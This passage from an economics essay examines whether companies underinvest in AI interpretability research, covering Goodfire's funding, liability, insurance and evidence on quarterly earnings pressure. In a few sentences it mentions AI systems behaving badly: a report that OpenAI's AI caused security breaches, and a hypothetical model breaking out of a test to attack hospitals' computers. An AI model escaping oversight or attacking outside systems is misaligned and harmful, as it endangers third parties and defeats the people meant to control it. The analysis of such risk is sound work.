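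Regulated companies might also buy interpretability results. US lenders, for example, must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Barclays have used interpretability for monitoring, which suggests that banks have a use for it. But a bank with its own researchers can apply published methods without paying the laboratory that developed them. A lender may also not need interpretability if it can identify its reasons for refusing credit without looking inside the model.

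Scientific discoveries may be worth more, but their value is harder for a company to keep. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which the company found by studying the internals of a model built by Prima Mente. A diagnostic test based on such markers could be valuable, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that natural correlations, such as the one between a substance in the blood and the right dose of a drug, are not patentable. Others can therefore use discoveries made through interpretability, just as they can use the methods.

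### Goodfire

Goodfire is a useful test of the private returns to interpretability research because it has no chatbot or cloud business to fund that work. It has raised $207 million in three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount ($m) | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2024 | 7 | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | April 2025 | 50 | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | February 2026 | 150 | B Capital |

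Anthropic joined Goodfire's second funding round, according to the startup's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times.

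Goodfire's first platform, Ember, gave customers direct access to a model's internal features. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists one commercial use, detecting personal data in several languages for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. A later platform, Silico, helps customers find faults in their models and correct them during training. Goodfire sets the price case by case and wants to offer smaller firms techniques that only a few top laboratories had before.

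A specialist supplier can overcome part of the spillover problem. The six companies in the earlier example would gain $260 million in total from the $100 million project. A supplier that charged each company half of that company's gain would collect $130 million and make a profit. Like Nelson's diversified company, a supplier with many customers can use more of its basic research. The supplier can also show a customer results on the customer's own model, which partly avoids Arrow's problem that buyers cannot judge information before they have it.

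A company can sell interpretability research only if others can't use it without paying, and Goodfire gives much of its general research away. In the free essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known evidence that neurons respond to unrelated concepts. He thinks researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) followed with methods for describing neurons and a public atlas of them. If Cammarata is right, every laboratory could save money on autoencoders without paying Goodfire.

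Experts disagree about Cammarata's theory. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Buyers would have trouble pricing such a disputed theory, so it makes sense to give it away and benefit from the attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire.

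Goodfire also benefits from research that others paid for. Cammarata came from OpenAI, where he helped develop early techniques for studying neurons, and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, led a research team at Google DeepMind. Goodfire used the open training data and software of Ai2, a nonprofit institute, to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

The investment in Goodfire is good evidence that investors expect interpretability to be profitable. It does not show which kinds will be, because a valuation reflects hopes for the whole business, and most of what Goodfire charges for is help with particular models. Goodfire says it believes in basic research and continues to invest in it. That research still has to compete with customer work for staff, or depend on investors who are willing to wait.

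### Results that also make a model more capable

Some results both explain a model and show how to build a better one. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed last time. That December Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tests based on this mechanism to find out what a competing type of network could not do, and designed a network, H3, that could.

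Goodfire now markets this connection to customers, telling them in *Build AI models the way you write software* that the internals that make a model interpretable also make it more capable. In one case it gave a materials-design model feedback from the model's own internals, and the model produced about 30% more viable candidates. Changes meant to improve a model's performance can also make it easier to interpret. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after ordinary design changes that engineers had introduced to help networks learn better.

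A company has more reason to pay for such research, and less reason to share it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would have the following effects:

| | If the company publishes ($m) | If it keeps the result secret ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company | 70 | 170 |
| Effect on rivals | +150 | −50 |
| Gain to everyone else | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 370 | 150 |
| Net gain to society after the cost | 270 | 50 |

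The company would lose $30 million if it had to publish the result but gain $70 million by keeping it secret, so it does the research and keeps the result secret. Society misses $220 million of the possible gain, even though there is no shortfall in spending, because the company fully funds a worthwhile project. A funder who wanted the result published would have to offer the company at least $100 million, the difference between the two outcomes, for research it would have done anyway.

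Goodfire may soon face a version of this choice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that will work within the company. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff, and will publish some of what they learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The more the work improves OpenAI's models, the more OpenAI could lose by letting rivals read about it.

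## Harm to third parties: a separate reason to invest too little

Premise 2 could hold even if knowledge never spilled over. For example, an AI company that can keep every discovery secret permanently might learn to tell, from a model's internal activity, when the model is about to break out of a test and attack outside computers. If those computers belong to hospitals that have never bought anything from the company, the research spares the hospitals a large loss, but the company receives none of that gain.

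Suppose the model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $40 billion, and a $100 million research project would cut the chance to 1%. On average, the project saves outsiders $400 million, four times its cost. If the company expects to pay a tenth of any loss, the project saves it only $40 million, so it doesn't fund the project. It would have to expect to pay at least a quarter of any loss to justify the expense.

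Companies have more reason to prevent harm to customers, because customers can leave. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects AI companies to spend heavily on preventing common errors, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy, because these put buyers off. Preventing a rare disaster that harms third parties brings much less competitive advantage. Premise 2 therefore applies to only part of interpretability research, and hardly at all to everyday debugging.

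Spillovers and harm also need different remedies. Publishing the method would help other developers prevent similar accidents, but it wouldn't give the company any more reason to fund the research. Making the company pay for accidents would give it more reason to fund the research, but not to publish the method. The company might also respond by testing the model for longer or releasing it later, so Premise 2 supports more safety effort of any kind, not interpretability in particular.

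The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. For example, when people use an AI system to make intimate images of others without their consent, the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer.

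They conclude only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to invest in research that reduces harm, and they do not estimate the size of any shortfall. They warn that interpretability methods require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. The case that outsiders bear much of the harm is therefore stronger than the case that interpretability research would prevent it.

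### How far liability closes the gap

Liability law is the usual way to make a company take account of harm to outsiders. If the company in the example had to pay for the whole loss, the project would save it $400 million in expected damages, so the company would go ahead with it. Outsiders do sometimes make AI companies pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was too large for its insurance to cover fully.

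Liability works less well when the loss exceeds what the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because nobody can collect more. It gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The utility might be wrong to build the plant at all, and may spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

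In a simplified version of his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If L is the loss, society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x) × L

A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x) × y instead, so it spends too little on care. The size of the shortfall depends on how much spending reduces the chance of an accident. If doubling the spending always halves that chance, the best amount to spend rises with the square root of the amount that could be lost. A firm with assets worth a quarter of the loss then spends half as much as it should, and accidents are twice as likely.

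The table applies this reasoning, and two complications, to the $100 million project.

| Situation | Expected damages without the project ($m) | Expected damages with it ($m) | Saving ($m) | Does the company fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can pay the whole loss | 800 | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| It has only $8 billion | 160 | 80 | 80 | No |
| It has only $8 billion, but owes nothing if it has done the project | 160 | 0 | 160 | Yes |
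| It can pay the whole loss, but victims can prove the cause only half the time | 400 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| The same, except that the project lets victims prove the cause every time | 400 | 400 | 0 | No |

A company with $8 billion declines the project if it is liable for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable only if it took too little care, so the company would accept the project if doing it counted as enough care. Shavell showed that this rule gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive, because proper care removes their liability entirely. A court could plausibly treat an established monitoring tool as part of reasonable care, but it is much less likely to treat fundamental research whose results nobody can predict that way. Regulators can also order precautions directly, as they do when they require explanations, but they have to know which precautions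 are worth ordering.

Whether AI companies could pay for a disaster they caused depends on its size. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid, while many AI start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money from investors. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that limited assets were not the main reason to expect too little care from AI companies. That seems right for a $20 billion loss, especially as the largest start-ups have grown quickly since. The conclusion is less reassuring for the worst disasters that advocates of safety research have in mind, which could cost more than any company owns.

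### When nobody can prove the cause

Victims also have to show who caused the harm, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can establish this for AI. Harm is often difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and the model's developer, the companies that build on it and the users all share responsibility. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of interpretability. If nobody can explain why a model acted as it did, a court will struggle to decide who should pay.

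Better interpretability could therefore make liability more effective, but the developer might not welcome that. In the example, suppose the company can pay in full but victims can prove the cause only half the time. The project is then worth $200 million to the company. If the same research also let victims prove the cause every time, accidents would still fall by half, but the company would pay for twice the share of them. It would save nothing, although society would still gain $400 million.

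Evidence from inside a model could also clear its developer, for instance by showing that a customer's changes caused the fault. Companies that expect this would have more reason to fund the research. Which effect is larger probably varies by case, but a company can't assume that its legal bills will fall just because its research makes accidents less likely.

### A supply chain in which the model provider spends too little

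Many people use AI through products that other companies have built on a developer's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market with one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version, the agencies bear the cost of such accidents through fines and lost reputation, and the provider bears none of it directly. Events happen in this order:

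1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much more to spend on making its own version safer.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead to the later steps, so the analysis starts from the end. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

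a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents before any additional safety training, N is the amount of useful safety data, and β is how quickly more data helps. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's data fits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own.

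Having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs, which helps it take sales from its rivals. Tsoy finds that competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, with five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each firm aims for about one and a half times as much safety data as would maximise that profit. This is still slightly less than would be best for society once the gains to consumers from cheaper products are included.

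The provider has a different problem. Each firm has a target for N, so if the provider does more, the firms do less and save money. The provider can recover some of that saving through its fees, but it bargains only after spending its own money, and the firms keep part of the benefit.

Suppose each of ten firms saves √n million dollars if the provider spends n million, and the provider gets half of the savings in fees. The provider's profit, 5√n − n, is largest when it spends $6.25 million. The net gain for the group as a whole, 10√n − n, is largest at $25 million. The provider therefore spends only a quarter of the best amount for the group, although the group still gets three quarters of the possible net gain. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but bargaining separately over fees does not bring this about.

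If the provider does so much that the firms add nothing of their own, the comparison becomes less clear, so Tsoy says only that the provider "may underinvest". The provider spends more on safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per use, because per-use fees discourage the firms from using the model.

This shortfall arises even in the basic version, which does not include harm to outsiders. Making the provider liable does not always increase safety spending. If the law moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. New liability increases spending if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it can reduce spending, because it makes the business less profitable.

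The analysis is a limited guide to interpretability research. Tsoy treats safety spending as collecting data, with smooth and predictable returns, whereas fundamental research may produce nothing for years. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, for which harm to outsiders matters most, and assumes that AI does not help any firm drive its rivals out of business. The bargaining problem seems most likely to apply to interpretability. A provider that pays to understand its AI model better also benefits everyone who builds on that model, but may recover only part of that benefit in fees.

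### Insurance that would pay for research

If a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, the law could require it to buy insurance. Suppose the company with $8 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected claims. The premium would be $400 million, or $200 million if the research project halved the risk, so the company would now fund the project. It probably wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. As Shavell explains, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on harm he would never have had to pay for.

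Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance could also pay for shared research. A single insurer that covered several developers would gain from anything that made their models safer. If five companies like the one in the example used the project's results, the insurer's expected claims would fall by $1 billion. The insurer would therefore have a reason to fund research whose benefits spill over from one developer to another, which would address premise 1 as well as premise 2. Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, so the developers would in effect share the cost.

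This has precedents. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants and does research. To buy a policy from the mutual, operators must belong to the institute, whose inspections affect their premiums.

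The nuclear case is limited evidence that insurance improves safety. Another insurer already covered the operators for harm to third parties before Three Mile Island, and that cover did not prevent the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders, but one accident is weak evidence for that. Federal regulators could also revoke an operator's licence, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from insurance. Trout also concedes that insurers seldom cooperate on research as the car insurers did.

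For AI, Trout thinks the government would have to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and encourage them to use one specialist insurer. It would also have to stop each developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurer that covers no one else.

The insurer must also be able to tell which companies are safer. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot. When insurers cannot observe care, research does not lower a company's premium, and the company has less of its own money at risk than it would without insurance. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues report, nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular kinds of harm. An insurer would have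 good reason to fund interpretability research that helped it measure the risk, but it would need some of the results before it could set sensible premiums. Compulsory insurance could also shut out small developers that cannot afford it.

Insurers seem to be moving away from AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it from their policies. In September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four policy measures to build a proper market. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its insurance policy might not provide "sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe and that insurers might lack the capacity to provide it, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*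 (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). If insurers will cover at most about $20 billion, compulsory insurance would still leave victims with much of a $40 billion loss when the company responsible could not pay the rest.

Even a well-run scheme might do little for fundamental research. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their policyholders' existing products, and says only that mechanistic interpretability might benefit. An insurer could more easily justify paying for a monitor that reduces next year's claims than for a general theory of how networks store concepts.

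## Quarterly earnings pressure: the theory and the evidence

Premise 3 is that firms, especially publicly traded ones, discount long-term returns too heavily. American public companies have long reported their profits every quarter, and financial analysts publish forecasts of those profits. Critics have argued for decades that managers neglect research to meet the forecasts. Several careful studies partly support this claim, but none covers interpretability research, and most can't show whether the projects that managers dropped were worth doing.

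### What counts as short-termism

Short-termism means giving up projects that are worth more than they cost in order to improve near-term results. Whether a project with a late payoff is worth funding depends on the discount rate, which should be the yearly return that investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company can spend $100 today to receive $300 in ten years. At a rate of 5%, the $300 is worth about $184 today (300 / 1.05^10), but at 15% it is worth only about $74. The project breaks even at a rate of about 11.6%.

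Even at 5%, a company might turn this project down for several reasons. If the project has an even chance of failing, the expected payment is $150, worth about $92 today, and the company is right to decline because the project costs $100. A manager who would lose his job after a failure might refuse even good odds, and this excessive risk aversion hurts shareholders who own many companies and can absorb one loss. Or the company may want to go ahead but be unable to raise the $100.

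The decision is short-termist only if the manager believes the project is worth $184, has the money, and still declines because the expense would reduce this quarter's profit. Outsiders see a rejected project whatever the reason, so short-termism is hard to measure.

Accounting rules make cutting research an easy way to raise short-term profit. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) explains that US companies must subtract R&D spending from profit immediately but spread the cost of a building over its life. Spending $100 million on research therefore lowers this year's profit by $100 million, while a $100 million building that lasts 20 years lowers it by about $5 million. Among the listed firms in the study, R&D averaged around 60% of profit. At that ratio, a firm could raise its profit by 3% by cutting R&D by 5%.

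### How rational investors can still cause short-termism

Many economists doubted that managers could gain from such cuts. If investors understand what a company is worth, giving up a good project should lower the share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may do it anyway, even when investors are perfectly rational. His model works as follows:

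1. Investors cannot observe a firm's lasting earning power. They see only its profit, which mixes lasting changes with temporary luck, and they use current profit to predict future profit.
2. Managers can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment, and investors cannot see them do it.
3. Managers care about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell shares, fear a takeover or need to raise money.
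4. They therefore inflate current profit.
5. Investors expect this and allow for it, so nobody is fooled. But a manager who stopped would make the firm look worse than it is.

Suppose a firm would naturally earn $100 million a year. Every year its managers bring forward $10 million of profit, which costs the firm $14 million the following year. The firm reports $96 million (100 + 10 − 14), and investors, who expect this practice, correctly infer that it could earn $100 million. If the managers stopped, the firm would report only $86 million that year (100 − 14). Investors would still assume that the managers had brought forward $10 million, conclude that natural profit had fallen to $90 million, and mark down the shares. The firm would be $14 million better off a year later, but this gain would come too late for managers who need a high share price now.

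Everyone would do better if managers never inflated profit and investors never suspected it. But if investors suspected nothing, any manager could gain by inflating profit. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

In the model, managers keep inflating profit until one more dollar today costs the firm this many dollars next year:

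(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × α / r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the share of their stock that managers will sell at today's price, and α is the weight that investors put on current profit. An extra dollar of profit now raises expected profit by α dollars in every later year, so it raises the value of the firm's stock by α/r. If managers sell nothing, the formula gives 1 + r, which is best for shareholders. With r at 10%, managers will demand the following returns from a new project:

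| Share of their stock that managers will soon sell | Investors put little weight on current profit (α = 0.1) | Investors put a lot of weight on it (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 34% | 83% |

Returns of 45% or 83% are too extreme to take literally. They arise because the model lets managers shift profit between years with nobody checking. The model is more useful for showing where to expect the problem.

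Earnings pressure should be weakest at firms whose current profit predicts little about their future profit. A start-up's future may depend on a product it hasn't developed yet, so investors learn little from this year's loss. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of such firms: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." By the same reasoning, a research business may face more pressure inside a mature, profitable company than on its own.

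Earnings pressure should also reduce spending most where investors cannot see it. Companies report R&D separately from other costs, so it is less exposed than, say, extra customer service. But investors usually see only the total, so they cannot easily tell whether the money goes to fundamental research or to next year's product.

Stein offers one suggestive case. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms, and the losses did not appear in Analog's own accounts. A 1985 change in accounting rules brought those losses into Analog's reported profit. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although the change did not affect what research the money could buy. Analog's in-house R&D, which had always reduced its reported profit, kept growing quickly.

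### What managers do near a profit target

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives on what their companies might do if they were about to miss a profit target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change accounting assumptions, which would cost the business nothing but might alarm regulators.

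The researchers also described a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. The project was no riskier than the rest of the business, so it was worth doing, but it would reduce that quarter's profit by ten cents a share. Analysts expected a profit of $1.90 a share.

| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
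|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The probability of pursuing the project fell by 21 percentage points when it would make the company miss the forecast. This is direct evidence of short-termism as defined above, because the question rules out a high discount rate and extra risk, and largely rules out a lack of good projects. Technology companies were more reluctant than others, with a probability of 51% when the project would make them miss the forecast.

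Two details complicate the result. Executives were least willing to go ahead in the last row, even though the company would miss its target by a wide margin whatever it did. Graham and colleagues found this surprising. It suggests that managers dislike any fall in profit, not just a missed forecast. The 46 private companies in the survey also gave much the same answers as the listed ones, which is odd if the stock market is to blame.

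Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part in the survey, and people do not always do what they say they would. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal later wrote that companies striving to hit profit targets destroyed more value than recent high-profile frauds had, but answers about hypothetical projects are weak evidence for such a large total.

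Terry examined about 11,000 annual results from some 1,500 listed US firms between 1990 and 2018. Firms were nearly 1.8 times as likely to just meet analysts' forecasts as to just miss them, evidently because many were adjusting something to reach the target. R&D growth was 4.4 percentage points lower at firms that just met the forecast than at firms that just missed it, and growth in their patents over the next four years was 23 points lower. Spending on buildings and equipment, which hardly affects current profit, did not clearly differ between the two groups.

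That pattern is consistent with managers cutting research to reach their targets. Terry warns that it is not causal evidence, because firms that just meet a forecast may differ in other ways from those that just miss. Managers still had good reason to care about meeting forecasts, since top executives at the firms that just met them earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave their jobs the following year.

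### Listed firms compared with private ones

If the stock market causes short-termism, private firms should invest more than listed ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, tested this using private firms' accounts from 2001 to 2011, which the firms' accountants had supplied. They matched each listed firm with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private firms invested 6.8% of their assets a year in buildings and equipment, while the listed firms invested 3.7%.

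Private firms also responded more to investment opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with 0.3% at listed firms. The gap disappeared in industries where share prices did not react to news about profits, which makes short-termism a more convincing explanation than, for example, lazy management.

The study is less informative about research at large companies. Asker and colleagues had no R&D figures for private firms. Most of the listed firms they could match were small, and the largest tenth of listed firms responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private firms did. The study's result is also hard to reconcile with Terry's, since he found no clear reduction in physical investment near profit targets. Perhaps being listed affects physical investment more gradually than through a rush to meet targets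 at the end of the quarter.

Shai Bernstein studied research more directly in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He compared US companies that went public with others that applied to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because they have lost confidence in their prospects, which would distort the comparison. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index just after each application, because a fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little to do with the quality of its later research.

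The newly listed companies produced about as many patents as before, but later patents cited them around 40% less than those of the companies that stayed private. Some of the best inventors left, and those who remained became less productive. The companies also used the money they raised to buy technology from others. So a listing seems to change the kind of research a company does more than the amount. Earnings pressure is only one possible reason, since inventors who can now sell their shares may leave because they are rich.

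### Cancer trials: impatience or patents?

Testing directly whether firms avoid slow research requires a measure of how long each project would take, including projects nobody began. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found one in cancer medicine. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, which a trial can do quickly if the patients are likely to die soon. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early-stage disease took 18.

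Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread beyond their original site. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. The gap might exist simply because early treatment and prevention are harder, so Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept quicker evidence than survival. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) gives the example of leukaemia, for which trials can measure a drug's effect on white blood cells instead. Among such cancers, those whose patients live longer did not attract less research.

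This shows that delay discourages research. According to the Institute for Progress, the study's estimates imply that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises R&D investment by 7% to 23%. But society also prefers quick results, so some of this response is sensible. Delay discouraged privately funded trials significantly more than publicly funded ones, which is better evidence of a distortion.

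Budish and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because firms are too impatient or because their patents expire too soon. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies normally apply for one before trials begin. A 3-year trial leaves them 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2, so even a perfectly patient firm would prefer the shorter trial.

Their model can separate the two effects by comparing the value a firm places on its years of protected sales with the value society places on all the years in which the drug is useful. In the table below, society counts each year's benefits as worth 95% of the previous year's, to allow for interest and the risk that something better replaces the drug. An impatient firm counts them as worth about 90%.

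| | Ratio if the trial takes 3 years | Ratio if the trial takes 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, patent that never expires | 100% | 100% |
| Patient firm, 20-year patent | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient firm, patent that never expires | 44% | 20% |
| Impatient firm, 20-year patent | 36% | 4% |

Either problem alone pushes firms towards the shorter trial, and the two together push harder. Budish and colleagues say their data cannot show which matters more. This limits what the study implies for interpretability, where patents protect little of the general knowledge. If short patents explain most of the result, the study is evidence about drug companies' ability to capture the value of slow research, which is closer to premise 1 than to premise 3.

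The study's best-known figure also includes losses that short-termism did not cause. The study estimates that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, explains that this comes to 1.07 years per patient, or $89 billion in total at $100,000 per year of life. The figure measures the loss from the delays themselves, and even patient firms with perfect patents would do less of the research that takes longest.

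### The sceptics' case

The simplest objection is that shareholders don't have to wait for a project to pay off. If a company starts a project that costs $100 and is worth $184, its shares should become $84 more valuable as soon as investors find out. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even traders who hold stock briefly therefore benefit from long-term investment. Rapid trading alone is thus not evidence of short-termism. But the argument requires investors to recognise a good project, and fundamental research is especially hard for outsiders to judge.

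Michael Jensen, a prominent defender of takeovers, added in 1986 that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment. Stein replied that short-termism would produce the same reaction, because if managers accept only projects that return 45%, any project they announce must be very good news.

Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that the long-run evidence does not support the complaints about short-termism that critics have made since around 1980. If the critics were right, American companies should by now be suffering from decades of neglected investment, but profits and share valuations have been high. Venture capital funds, which back young private companies, should also have earned exceptional returns by picking up the projects that listed companies neglected, but Kaplan finds that they generally have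 not.

Mark Roe of Harvard Law School argues similarly in *Missing the Target* (2022). R&D has grown as a share of the American economy, and investors have put very high values on technology companies that spend heavily on the future. He also stresses that money shareholders take out of one company can fund another, so the economy may be no worse off when a mature firm cuts research.

These arguments make it hard to believe that short-termism has crippled American business. They are less convincing against the claim that it has caused a moderate loss, concentrated in slow research. High profits can come from weak competition as well as wise investment. More importantly, if a company cancels research that would mainly have helped other people, their loss will never show up in its profits.

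High valuations for unprofitable firms are also consistent with Stein's model, since investors put little weight on those firms' current results. But a company that investors reward for growth today may face pressure for profit later. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how the stock market can shift its emphasis between growth and profit margins, and how firms change their strategies in response.

Earnings pressure can also do some good, because managers may overspend on research to gain prestige or run a larger organisation. When Terry built this tendency into a model of the American economy, profit targets restrained it and raised the average firm's value by about 1%. But they also slowed economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and reduced social welfare by about 1%, because other firms lost the benefit of the cancelled research.

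In Terry's model, earnings pressure makes companies more valuable to their shareholders, and it harms society mainly through lost spillovers. This complicates the six-premise argument, which treats impatience and spillovers as separate causes. If Terry is right, earnings pressure worsens the failure in premise 1, but shareholders would have little reason to support removing it.

Almeida, Fos and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation Under Pressure*, found more favourable effects. They studied companies that could reach an earnings-per-share target by buying back shares. A company with a profit of $100 million and 50 million shares earns $2.00 a share. If it buys back a million shares, it earns $2.04 a share without any rise in total profit. Companies that would narrowly miss the target without a buyback have a strong reason to do one, but they have to find the cash for it. The researchers compared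 them with companies that would narrowly meet the target without one.

The companies under earnings pressure spent less on R&D, but over the next four quarters they produced more patents, which were also more valuable and more often cited. Companies with a poor record of turning R&D into patents made the cuts, while those with a good record moved money to more novel projects. This suggests that managers often know which research to drop.

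The finding is less reassuring for fundamental research, because the gains were concentrated in fast-innovating industries and a year is too short to reveal the loss of a ten-year project. Terry followed patents for four years, compared different groups of companies, and found a decline.

### Whether less frequent reporting would help

If quarterly targets distort decisions, reporting less often might help. In September 2025, President Trump proposed that American companies report every six months instead of every three, which he said would save money and let managers focus on running their businesses. Past changes in how often companies must report give mixed evidence on whether this would increase investment.

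In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam examined American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Investment fell substantially at companies that began to report more often, compared with companies that kept the same schedule.

A more recent test comes from Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017) that neither change had a material effect on investment. The British rule may have created less pressure than the American one because it was milder, allowing companies to describe the quarter in words without publishing full accounts.

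Fewer than a tenth of the British companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. One possible reason, based on Stein's model, is that investors used to quarterly figures may suspect that a company that stops publishing them is hiding something, so even managers who would prefer a longer horizon may be reluctant to be the first to stop.

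## How far stock-market pressure reaches AI companies

Premise 3 applies most directly to publicly traded companies. Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet and Meta listed long ago, and OpenAI has not listed yet. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the people in charge at any of the four companies.

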